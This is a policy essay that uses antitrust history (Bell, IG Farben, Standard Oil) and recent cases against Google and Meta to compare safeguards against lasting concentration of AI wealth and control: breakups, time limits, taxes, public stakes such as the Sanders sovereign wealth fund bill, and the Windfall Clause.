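There is much better data on the Bell System, the group of companies through which AT&T ran most American telephones. In 1949 the government sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, which made its equipment. The Defense Department lobbied to keep the group together, and in 1956 the government settled for rules on Bell's conduct instead of a breakup. Bell had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents free of charge and stay out of every business except telecommunications.

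Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, studied how often later patents by other companies cited Bell's patents, since a citation suggests that one invention builds on another. Citations of Bell's patents followed the same trend as citations of similar patents from other companies until 1956. Over the next five years, citations of Bell's patents rose by 17% relative to the similar patents, or about 1,000 citations in total. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6% among large, old companies. The overall effect is similar to the 20% that Moser and Voena found for seized German patents.

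According to the American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), the difference in citations had disappeared by about 1961, roughly when the patents expired. But Watzinger and colleagues found 25% more patents in the affected fields than in similar ones during the first five years, and the gap kept growing after that. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore thought the lawsuit against Bell had helped start the commercial semiconductor industry, because Bell had invented the transistor and now licensed it freely.

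However, follow-on invention didn't increase in telecommunications equipment, the market the government had sued over. Rivals could use Bell's patents for free, but they couldn't reach Bell's customers because its local telephone companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else.

A compulsory licence for an AI leader's patents or model weights could fail for the same reason. If the leader also controlled the phones or cloud services through which most people used AI, rivals might build an equally good model and still find few customers.

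### Splitting up Bell

The government sued again in 1974, this time accusing Bell of using its local telephone networks to keep out competing equipment makers and long-distance companies. In 1982 AT&T agreed to a breakup that took effect on 1 January 1984. Seven independent regional companies took over the local networks and had to connect every long-distance company on equal terms. AT&T kept the long-distance business, Western Electric and most of Bell Laboratories.

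Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared patenting in technologies related to telecommunications with patenting in other technologies in the same broader class. They counted a technology as related if Bell had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974. The two groups had followed similar trends before the settlement. Between 1982 and 1990, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year in the Bell technologies than expected from the comparison (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%), or 1,065 extra patents a year.

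Bell's patenting fell by about 24% relative to a weighted combination of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, but its successors produced more highly cited patents than before. Companies that already held patents accounted for 63% of the overall increase in patenting, which suggests that many capable rivals had been waiting for a chance to enter. The share of equipment that Bell's companies bought from Western Electric fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. Watzinger and Schnitzer used a similar method to study Standard Oil and found that patents in oil technologies rose by 14.9% after that breakup.

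Patents measure invention rather than wealth. The AT&T breakup left ownership unchanged, because shareholders received one share in each of the seven regional companies for every ten AT&T shares they held. But AT&T had about three million shareholders and none as dominant as Rockefeller had been at Standard Oil, so no one was in a position to control all the companies.

The parts also merged again. By the end of 2006, two of the seven regional companies had absorbed four of the others, and one of the two had bought AT&T and taken its name.

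### Splitting up IG Farben

IG Farben, a German chemical company formed by a merger in 1925, accounted for 5.8% of all patents by German inventors before the Second World War. It used forced and slave labour during the war and built one of its most advanced factories at Auschwitz. The Allies confiscated the company in 1945 and by 1952 had split it into BASF, Bayer, Hoechst and about a dozen smaller companies.

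Some of the motives were political. Müller's *Sovereignty Trade-Offs between Politics and the Economy* describes an American plan for many small companies, meant to create a democratic state free from the influence of German business. West German officials and business leaders wanted less drastic changes, and the final split left three large successors. Shareholders again received shares in the new companies in proportion to their old holdings.

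*Competition and Innovation* (Poege, 2022) uses the breakup of IG Farben to study how competition affects invention. The standard measure of concentration adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares. A field in which one company owned every patent would score 10,000, and one shared equally by three companies would score about 3,333. Poege estimates how much the breakup would have reduced this score in each of 135 areas of chemistry, using pre-war patents and the places where IG Farben's inventors worked.

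Patenting followed similar trends across areas before the breakup, but afterwards it grew much faster where concentration had fallen further. Poege's main estimate implies 77% more patents in an area where the concentration score fell by 200 points than in one with no change. A second measure, based only on how IG Farben's own patents were divided among the occupation zones or successors, gives a smaller effect of about 20% for a typical difference between areas. Companies that had never belonged to IG Farben accounted for most of the increase, but the successors also patented more.

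Germany was changing in many other ways that could have affected the results. Poege checked whether bomb damage, dismantled factories or the division of the country could explain the pattern, and the results held up. But the successors also received free licences to each other's patents, so the study can't fully separate the effects of the breakup from those of sharing technology.

In one respect, an AI company would be easier to split than United Shoe, which had a single factory, because each successor could receive a complete copy of the model's weights. The court would still have to divide the data centres, engineers and chip contracts.

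A court that broke up a company would also have to decide who controlled the parts. If each successor kept the original company's voting rules, the founders would control all of them. The court could instead make the company sell one part to a new owner. That would reduce the founders' control but leave them about as rich as before, because the sale price would go to the company they still owned.

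### Would these monopolies have faded anyway?

Crandall argues that breakups have done very little for consumers. He looked for lower prices and higher output after the most important cases and found clear gains only after the AT&T breakup. He thinks regulators could have achieved those gains more cheaply by requiring local networks to connect every long-distance company on equal terms.

On Standard Oil, Crandall's case is fairly strong. Before the breakup, new oil fields in Texas, Oklahoma and California had let companies such as Gulf and Texaco grow where Standard's pipelines gave it no control. By 1911, competitors already supplied nearly 70% of the country's fuel oil, 34% of its gasoline and a quarter of its kerosene.

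Crandall's view of AT&T is less convincing. Watzinger and Schnitzer note that invention increased after the breakup even though federal regulators had already spent more than 60 years trying to open up the telephone market by changing Bell's conduct. (Crandall had also consulted for Microsoft, which was then fighting its own breakup.) The two sides measure different things, so a breakup could increase invention without visibly affecting prices in the first few years.

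Crandall is also skeptical of conduct remedies. In *Injunctive Relief in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (2004), he and Kenneth Elzinga examined ten of them, including the orders against United Shoe and AT&T. They concluded that some had only created legal and compliance costs and that others had probably harmed consumers.

The Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil but refused to break up U.S. Steel in 1920. In *Rewriting History*, Comanor and Scherer (1995) consider what would have happened if the Court had done the reverse, comparing later trends in market share, productivity and plant size. U.S. Steel's share of American steel production fell from around two-thirds in 1901 to about a third by the 1950s, so a dominant company can lose its position without a breakup. But that took half a century, and the decline in market share doesn't show what early shareholders did with their dividends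 in the meantime.

### Google, Meta and a changing market

ChatGPT appeared during the latest antitrust cases. The government had sued Google over search two years earlier, in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly by paying Apple, Samsung and others to make its search engine the exclusive default. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022.

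In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, Chrome, its voice assistant and its Gemini AI app, so Google can't pay a phone maker to keep other companies' chatbots off the phones it makes. Google must also share some of its search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. In December 2025 he limited default contracts for search and AI apps to one year, so rivals can compete for the default position every year. The restrictions last for six years.

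Google may still pay to be the default as long as the contract isn't exclusive. Mehta thought a complete ban on payments would hurt Google's partners, and that well-funded AI companies were already challenging Google. Vaheesan (2026) objects in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that companies as rich as Apple and Samsung could manage without the money. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in court. The states that joined the case argue more generally that Google is "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct," according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

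Both sides have appealed. The government wants a stricter remedy (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026), while Google wants the court to overturn the original ruling and argues that it won by competing on merit (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). They jointly asked the court to hear the case as soon as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

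Google also avoided a breakup in a separate case about online advertising. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled against the company in April 2025, but in September 2026 she declined to make it sell any of its advertising businesses. She ordered it to change its conduct instead, according to Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*.

The government got no remedy in its case against Meta. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued in December 2020 over Meta's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had to show that Meta had a current monopoly, not just a past one, and had failed to do so. TikTok and YouTube had become serious competitors, and people had largely stopped using Meta's apps to follow their friends. Meta says that friends' posts now make up less than 15% of what people see in Facebook's feed and 5% of what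 they see in Instagram's (MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026)). The FTC has asked an appeals court to revive the case.

If the Meta ruling stands, an AI company could hold an illegal monopoly for three years, lose it to a competitor's better model, and face no court order in a similar FTC case. The FTC couldn't recover the profits in such a case either, because the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the law under which the agency asks courts to stop illegal conduct doesn't let it collect money.

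### Mergers and deals that avoid merger review

Antitrust law can work much faster when a company wants to buy a rival, because the government can sue before the purchase goes through. Nvidia agreed to buy the chip designer Arm in 2020. The FTC sued in December 2021, and Nvidia abandoned the deal about two months later.

AI companies can get much of what a merger would give them by hiring a start-up's staff and licensing its technology. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection and paid about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI that August. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, and hired its founder and other senior staff. The press reported a price of about $20 billion.

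American companies generally have to notify the government before a large purchase of shares or assets. Hiring people doesn't count as a purchase, and a non-exclusive licence usually doesn't either, so a large company can often hire a start-up's staff and license its technology without giving notice. The start-up continues to exist, so the deal doesn't look like a takeover, but the people most likely to build a competing product now work for the larger company.

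Regulators can still challenge such deals. In September 2024 Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection counted as a merger, but cleared it because Inflection had been a weak competitor. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency would look at whether companies were using these deals to avoid review. A lawsuit after a deal would be harder to win than one that stopped it, since a court can't order engineers to return to their old employer.

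### Whether a case can finish in time

Open-weight models usually match the leader's current model within months, so a five-year case would outlast several generations of models. If a company stayed ahead by releasing better ones, a court might still impose a remedy while the company was dominant, but a lead of only two or three years would probably end before any remedy began.

If a ban on illegal contracts came after five years, it would slow the company's growth from then on but leave it with whatever share of wealth it had already gained.

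Some authorities can act before a case is over. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp, weeks after it began investigating them. In February 2026 the European Commission said it intended to issue a similar order for the other countries it covers. American judges can also issue temporary orders but rarely do in monopolisation cases. An early order is riskier because the authority may later find the conduct legal.

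Antitrust law can also take back some illegal profits. In a review of remedies, the US Department of Justice quoted the Supreme Court's view that a remedy should "deprive the defendants of any of the benefits of the illegal conduct". In practice, this happens mostly through private lawsuits. Customers and competitors can claim three times their losses, usually for the four years before they sue. If an illegal monopoly had overcharged customers by $10 billion a year, four years of damages could reach $120 billion, though most cases settle for much less.

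European regulators can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue, but usually stay well below that. In September 2025 the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, about 3% of its parent company's profit in 2024.

All these measures depend on proof that the company broke the law. If an AI company became worth $10 trillion because its model was better than anyone else's, a court would have no antitrust grounds to break it up or take any of the money, however long its owners kept it.

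## Which legal safeguards would hold?

Antitrust courts can't take wealth from a company that broke no law, so any wider protection against lasting control has to come from legislation or from promises companies make.

- *Timing*: does it act before the leader's gains become entrenched? An antitrust case that lasts five years usually doesn't.
- *Staying power*: does it survive lobbying and a change of government?
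- *Reach*: can the holder escape by moving abroad or restructuring?
- *Restraint*: does it also limit arbitrary seizure by the state? A law that takes control from a founder and gives it to a president leaves just as much power in one place.

### Time limits

A patent ends on schedule without anyone having to sue or pass a law. A legislature could also put end dates on exclusive contracts and founders' extra votes. Each term would run from the day the holder acquired the right, so nobody would first have to work out who was ahead in AI. Owners would know the end date when they invested, so they would have little basis for calling the expiry a seizure.

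Owners can persuade legislators to postpone an end date, though. In 1998, after lobbying by Disney and other companies, Congress added twenty years to existing copyrights, and the Supreme Court upheld the extension in *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003). Mickey Mouse's first films, due to lose protection at the end of 2003, kept it until the end of 2023.

A limit on exclusive contracts would help rivals sooner. If no AI company could reserve a supplier's whole output for more than two years, a competitor with an equally good model would wait at most two years to bid. But the leader could respond by buying the supplier, and ownership doesn't expire. The limit would therefore work only alongside merger review, which can stop a purchase before it closes.

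Britain's time limit on founders' extra votes lasted less than three years. In December 2021 it let founders keep extra votes in the main category of its stock market for up to five years after listing. The regulator dropped the limit for founders in July 2024 to attract more companies to London. American states also compete for companies, so a Delaware limit would send founders to Texas. A national limit would probably need an act of Congress, because in 1990 a federal appeals court struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission rule on unequal votes as beyond the agency's powers.

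A time limit on trusts' tax exemption would come too late to matter much, because it would restrain a founder's great-grandchildren rather than the founder. From 2011 the Obama administration repeatedly proposed ending a family trust's exemption from the generation-skipping tax after 90 years, but Congress never agreed. Under that limit, a family that started with 2% of all wealth, and whose wealth grew two percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, would have 11% before the exemption ended. Congress also tends to spare trusts that already exist, as it did when it introduced the tax in 1986.

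### Duties to license and powers to take back

Compulsory licences spread German chemistry and Bell's electronics to other companies, but only after a war in the German case and seven years of litigation in Bell's. A duty to license that applied from the start would avoid such delays, but companies could evade it, like any rule about patents, by patenting less and keeping more secret. Extending the duty to model weights would close that loophole, but would also give dangerous abilities to anyone who qualified for a licence.

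How well a duty to license would hold depends heavily on who decides when it applies. Since 1980, American agencies have had the power to make owners license patents on inventions the government helped fund, for example if the owner isn't bringing the invention to market. No agency used this power in its first 45 years, despite several requests over expensive drugs. Then, in August 2025, the Commerce Department threatened to use it against Harvard, which was in a political dispute with the Trump administration. If officials can choose when to use such a power, they may leave it unused against rich companies but use it to punish opponents.

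The American law on hydroelectric dams is an example of a more tightly written reserved power. Since 1920, a private company has needed a federal licence to dam most large American rivers, and the licence lasts at most fifty years. When it ends, the government may take over the dam for roughly what the owner invested in it, less depreciation. The price expressly excludes goodwill and future revenue, so the owner recovers its investment but not the value of its monopoly. Because every owner accepted these terms before building, such a takeover would be much easier to defend in court than an unexpected one.

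A government could offer AI companies similar terms for things they can get only from the state. In 2025, for instance, the Energy Department chose four of its sites for private AI data centres, and a lease of public land can contain a fixed term and an agreed buyout price. But a lease covers only the building. Chips wear out within a few years, and the owner can copy the weights elsewhere. Regulators have also usually renewed the dam owners' licences, so this kind of power may have less effect in practice than its terms suggest.

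### What a tax would have to do

A yearly wealth tax reduces a holder's growth advantage by roughly the tax rate. If a holder's wealth grows 10 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, a 2% tax cuts the advantage to about 8 points. A holder who started with 2% of all wealth would then have about 9% after twenty years, instead of 13%. A 2% tax could stop an ordinary fortune from outgrowing the economy, but stopping the fortune of a very successful AI founder might take a rate near 10%.

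Inheritance taxes act much more slowly. A 40% tax every thirty years has the same effect as a yearly wealth tax of about 1.7%, and the first payment on a fortune made by a forty-year-old may be forty or fifty years away. Family trusts avoid many later payments, and companies and foundations don't die, so they don't trigger the tax.

A tax on extraordinary profits can start within months. Congress taxed excess profits during both world wars and the Korean War, at rates of up to 95% in the Second World War. It ended each tax within about three years of the end of the fighting, but such a tax might last long enough to cover a short AI lead. The bigger problem is that American law lets companies deduct the full cost of most new equipment immediately. A leader that spent all its income on chips would report little or no profit, and so pay little or no tax while it was turning a temporary lead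 into lasting assets.

*Eyal Reviews Harpaz's Taxing AI* (Eyal, 2026) describes a plan to tax companies that rely heavily on AI and, if wages later shrink as a source of revenue, to introduce a broad consumption tax. Deciding which companies count would be difficult, although American tax law already sorts companies by the kind of income or assets they have. A consumption tax could pay for generous public services, but a founder who spends a thousandth of their wealth each year would pay almost none of that wealth in tax and keep growing richer relative to everyone else.

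A government that imposes a one-time levy may also struggle to convince owners that it won't impose another. Hemel (2024) argues in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History* that low taxes have a similar problem, because they let inequality grow until voters may demand something drastic. A constitutional ban on heavy taxes doesn't guarantee that taxes will stay low either, since later judges can reinterpret it and later governments can ignore it.

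A modest yearly tax might therefore make owners safer. But it would also give officials the records and valuations to impose a much heavier one, so Hemel thinks the effect on owners' safety depends on which other institutions could block the heavier tax. Even a modest wealth tax is hard to enact in the United States, given the constitutional doubts about a federal one and California's vote in November 2026.

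### Owners at home and owners abroad

The owner's home country also matters a great deal. Wossnig's simulation compares a country whose residents own the AI with one that pays a foreign owner for it. The owner collects the same licence fee in both cases.

When the owner lives in the country, the fee stays there and increases inequality among residents. The Gini coefficient for wealth settles at about 0.60, and the richest tenth own about 47% of all wealth, compared with about 0.54 and 44% when the owner is foreign. A wealth tax of 5% a year brings inequality back to roughly the level under foreign ownership, because the people who receive the fee have to pay the tax.

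When the owner lives abroad, a tax on residents' wealth doesn't touch the fee. Home inequality looks lower only because the richest person in the story lives somewhere else, and that person gradually buys the country's companies. Taxes that collect money where customers use the AI, or as the fee leaves the country, slow this down:

| Tax on a foreign-owned AI industry | Foreign share of the country's capital | Wealth Gini |
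|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 0.544 |
| 15% on income from robots | 64% | 0.540 |
| 10% on AI revenue | 51% | 0.535 |
| 30% on licence fees leaving the country, paid out to residents | 40% | 0.506 |

The ranking is more reliable than the numbers. The fee is an assumption, and the figures come from a version in which foreigners can spend it only on the country's assets. If they spent some of it on the country's goods, they would end up owning less. Tax treaties commonly limit taxes on outgoing licence fees to well below 30%, and the United States has objected strongly to other countries' taxes on digital revenue.

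The wealth tax reduces inequality much more in an earlier part of the simulation, which has no separate AI industry. There, a 2% rate cuts the Gini coefficient from 0.63 to about 0.15. The model assumes that each percentage point of tax drives about 2% of household shares abroad. But it also assumes that the government takes shares at book value, with no fall in price and no trouble selling them, and Wossnig treats the size of the effect as an upper limit.

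The United States is in the first position, because most founders of its leading companies live there. It also taxes its citizens wherever they live, and it taxes many rich people who give up citizenship on their unrealised gains. A federal wealth tax would therefore be hard to escape by moving, though a founder could avoid a Californian one by moving to Texas. In Britain, Kenya or any other country that buys its AI from abroad, wealth and inheritance taxes would miss the main gains.

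### Taking half the shares

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026, would have the public own AI companies instead of taxing their owners. It would cover any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI hardware, large AI models or advanced robots.

Each company would have to issue enough new shares to give the government half of every class. If it had 100 million ordinary shares and 10 million with ten votes each, it would issue the same number of each to the government. Existing owners would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. A founder with 60% of the votes would then have 30%. Whenever the company later issued more shares, including to employees, it would have to issue the same number to the government.

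Companies in other lines of business would have 90 days to separate their AI operations completely, with no common directors and no parent company that does anything else. Google would have to give up its AI business, and Google and Amazon would apparently have to give up their shares in Anthropic.

Seven commissioners, no more than four from one party, would run the AI sovereign wealth fund proposed by Sen. Bernie Sanders, voting the government's shares and choosing directors. The president would nominate them from lists drawn up by the leaders of Congress. Each year the fund would make 5% of its value available for cash payments and public services. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, gives the fund's expected size, and 5% of that is $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each American.

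It isn't clear where the fund's cash would come from. The tax law professor Reuven Avi-Yonah points out in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (2026) that AI companies don't usually pay dividends. To give the fund $350 billion, they would have to pay out $700 billion, since private shareholders would own the other half. If the government instead sold 5% of its remaining shares every year, its stake would fall from 50% of each company to about 24% after fourteen years.

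The bill grew out of a proposal by two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, who are less worried about this. They argue in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that the fund could sell shares regularly without losing its influence, or borrow against them. They are right for the first few years, because a holder with 30% usually dominates a company whose other shareholders are scattered, though it would not dominate one whose founders held another 30%.

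The Sanders bill is well timed for future leaders, because a company would give up half its shares when it reached $200 million in revenue, long before anyone knew it would become a leader. It would come late for companies already worth a trillion dollars, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

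The bill has good reach inside the United States. If an AI company moved its headquarters abroad, tax law would usually still treat it as American as long as its old shareholders held more than half of it, or its managers and much of its business stayed in the United States. There is an exception for companies with substantial business in the country they move to. The bill could not make a company founded in China or France issue shares to the U.S. Treasury, so new founders would have a reason to start outside the United States.

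### A tax or a taking?

Whether the government would owe the shareholders anything depends on whether the share issue counts as a tax or a taking. Ilya Somin's better-known view is that calling it a tax changes nothing, but *Sharing the Algorithm*, by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, defends the tax reading with some unusual precedents. In *Leonard v. Earle* (1929), for example, the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. A government may therefore collect a tax in something other than money.

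The argument that issuing new shares only dilutes the old ones, and doesn't confiscate them, is weak. If a company worth $1 trillion doubles its share count and gives all the new shares to the Treasury, its owners lose $500 billion, the same amount they would lose if the Treasury took half the old shares.

A better argument concerns how closely shares resemble money. Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that this is the biggest legal hurdle, since courts are more likely to see a taking when the government demands one specific thing that money can't replace. Anyone can buy or sell listed shares in seconds, which makes them much like cash. That helps the case for the bill with Nvidia or Anthropic, but less with OpenAI, which isn't listed. The bill would also clearly give the government more than the shares' cash value, because it includes directors and votes.

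Courts also consider whether a charge falls on a broad group or a few targets, and whether the money goes to general spending or to one purpose. The bill covers a whole industry, probably including companies like Dell and IBM as well as the AI laboratories, which helps its defense, but paying into a dedicated fund weakens it. A court would more likely than not call it a taking. Since owners can usually sue only for compensation, the government would likely owe around $7 trillion for the stake instead of getting it free. Letting companies pay in cash, at a much lower rate, would make the measure far safer legally.

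### Would a part-owner still regulate?

A government with half the shares in every large AI company would lose money whenever it made one of them slow down. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) cites Norway as a warning, because its sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, owns big stakes in oil companies. The stakes don't seem to have made the companies greener, but Norway's dependence on them has held back its own climate policy. The article recommends sharing the money through taxes and controlling the companies separately, through regulation.

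R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* adds that the commission would be under pressure to deliver a payment to voters on time, above all before elections. It also expects bailouts, even though the bill forbids using the fund for them. The government-sponsored mortgage companies had to state on their bonds that the government didn't guarantee them, and it rescued them anyway. (The article is less convincing when it says the tax would drain cash that companies need for research. The bill collects new shares, and uses revenue only to decide which companies it covers.)

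The government already has a financial interest in the companies it regulates. It takes 21% of their taxable profits, and the economist Dean Baker has proposed replacing that tax with an equivalent block of shares. The bill is also meant to limit the conflict of interest by letting the government's directors put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit without risking a lawsuit. A stake adds a yearly payment that voters notice. Alaska has paid its residents from an oil fund for decades, and although the payment fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, the fund itself has lasted fifty years under governors of both parties.

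The larger danger is that a president could gain control of the votes. The Volokh Conspiracy asks the bill's progressive supporters whether they would want a president like Trump to control the AI industry. The bill would let a president dismiss commissioners only for good cause, but in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss members of several independent agencies with similar protection while their lawsuits continued. If a future court let the president replace the commissioners at will, one person could cast half the votes at every large AI company, whereas no founder today controls more than one of them.

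### Smaller stakes, by agreement

The US government can also get shares by bargaining. In 2025 it turned a grant to Intel into a stake of about 10%, which was worth five times as much by mid-2026, according to *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026). Wilkins and Tucker support public ownership but criticise how little public debate there was. By November 2026 the government owned shares in 40 companies. *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) describes the purchases as bids for control with no plan for selling.

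OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that the leading AI companies each give the government 5% of their shares, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Even if every company in Sanders's bill did so, the fund would be a tenth the size of the bill's and could pay each American about $100 a year. The main limit on any voluntary plan is that the companies with the most to lose can decline, and eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reports that Microsoft and Meta have shown little interest.

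Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect a negotiated government stake to come without voting rights, and think this administration or the next could undo it as privately as it was made. They suspect the companies would get lighter regulation in return. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes all government stakes, negotiated or not, because he thinks officials who own part of an industry will start choosing which companies and technical approaches succeed. He would rely on broad taxes and general rules.

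Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, separates the question of which forms of ownership distribute AI's gains from the question of which improve public oversight, which people often merge in this debate. A 5% stake without votes could only distribute gains. Avi-Yonah prefers a *golden share*, which has little or no financial value but lets the government veto certain decisions, as it now can at U.S. Steel. This improves oversight but does not distribute the gains, so the founders stay just as rich. It also gives whoever is in office a veto with few limits, so it fails the test of restraint about as badly as the Sanders bill.

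### Promising to share a windfall

Companies could also bind themselves before they are rich. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors proposed a *Windfall Clause*, in which an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become extremely large compared with the world economy. A company far from such profits gives up almost nothing by signing and gains goodwill with employees and governments.

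Suppose the clause took 1% of yearly profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of profits between 1% and 10%. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so a company that made $100 billion in profit would owe nothing, while one that made $2 trillion would owe about $171 billion.

American courts often refuse to enforce a promise to make a gift, because the other side gave nothing in return. To make the promise binding, several companies could make it to each other, or one company could sign a contract with a charity that takes on duties of its own. Shareholders might object that directors are giving away their money. O'Keefe et al. reply that courts let directors make reasonable gifts that help the business, and that a clause signed early does help it, for the same reasons that make companies willing to sign.

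Avoiding the clause would be easier than breaking it. The company could move its best technology to a new firm with the same owners, or keep reinvesting so it never showed a profit. It could also renegotiate with the charity, which might prefer a certain $1 billion now to an uncertain $171 billion later. A careful contract would cover related companies and successors, but a very capable AI might find gaps the drafters missed. Giving the charity shares at the start would be more secure, since it would own part of the company instead of a claim on profits, which managers can shrink.

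No leading AI company appears to have adopted a Windfall Clause. OpenAI came closest in 2019, when it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. The company abolished the limit when it reorganised in 2025, before any investor had come near it, and gave the nonprofit ordinary shares instead. It first had to satisfy the attorneys general of two states, so the promise had some force. But the limit lasted six years and ended when it made raising money harder.

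### How the safeguards compare

None of these measures passes all four tests. The ones that best restrain the state are slow or easy to avoid, and the ones that act fastest against a founder give the most power to whoever governs next. Fixed-term permits with an agreed buyout price come closest, but they cover only what the state grants. A federal wealth tax would do more to limit owners' wealth, and a federal time limit on extra votes would do more to limit their control, but Congress would have to pass both over the owners' opposition. The limit on votes may be easier to pass because it would cost the owners no money.

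| Safeguard | Timing | Staying power | Reach | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent expiry | Weak: 20 years outlasts most leads | Fair: Congress has extended copyrights | Good: a new owner gets the same end date | Good: owners know the date |
| Time limit on exclusive contracts | Good: rivals can soon bid again | Untested | Weak: the leader can buy the supplier | Good: one rule for everyone |
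| Time limit on extra votes | Fair: control lasts some years | Weak: Britain dropped its limit | Good only if federal | Good: owners keep their shares |
| Duty to license patents | Fair: rivals need years to learn | Weak: officials may never use it | Weak: companies can keep secrets instead | Weak if officials choose the targets |
| Fixed-term permit with a set buyout price | Good if the terms come first | Fair: regulators tend to renew | Fair: buildings stay, weights can move | Good: date and price are fixed |
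| 90-year cap on trusts | Weak: acts after three generations | Weak: Congress spares existing trusts | Fair: a company or foundation can replace the trust | Good: takes nothing at once |
| Yearly wealth tax | Good: starts at once | Weak: voters and courts may reject it | Good for residents, poor for foreign owners | Fair: eases pressure for seizure but equips officials for it |
| Inheritance tax | Weak: may be decades away | Fair: the tax has lasted but has large exemptions | Weak: trusts avoid it | Good: applies once, by rule |
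| Excess-profits tax | Good: Congress has acted within months | Weak: Congress ended each one | Weak: reinvestment hides profit | Fair: rates can approach 100% |
| Tax on AI revenue or licence fees | Good: collects from the first sale | Fair: the United States objects | Good: follows the customers | Fair: officials can raise the rate |
| 50% public stake | Good for future leaders, late for present ones | Fair: hard to pass, and a later Congress could sell | Fair: new companies can start abroad | Poor: half the votes could pass to a president |
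| Negotiated stake | Fair: depends on a deal | Weak: the next administration can undo it | Weak: companies can refuse | Poor: officials bargain case by case |
| Golden share | Good: works at once | Fair: each government uses it differently | Fair: covers only companies that issue one | Poor: a veto with few limits |
| Windfall Clause | Good if signed early | Weak: OpenAI dropped its profit limit | Weak: owners can move the profits | Good: gives the state no new power |
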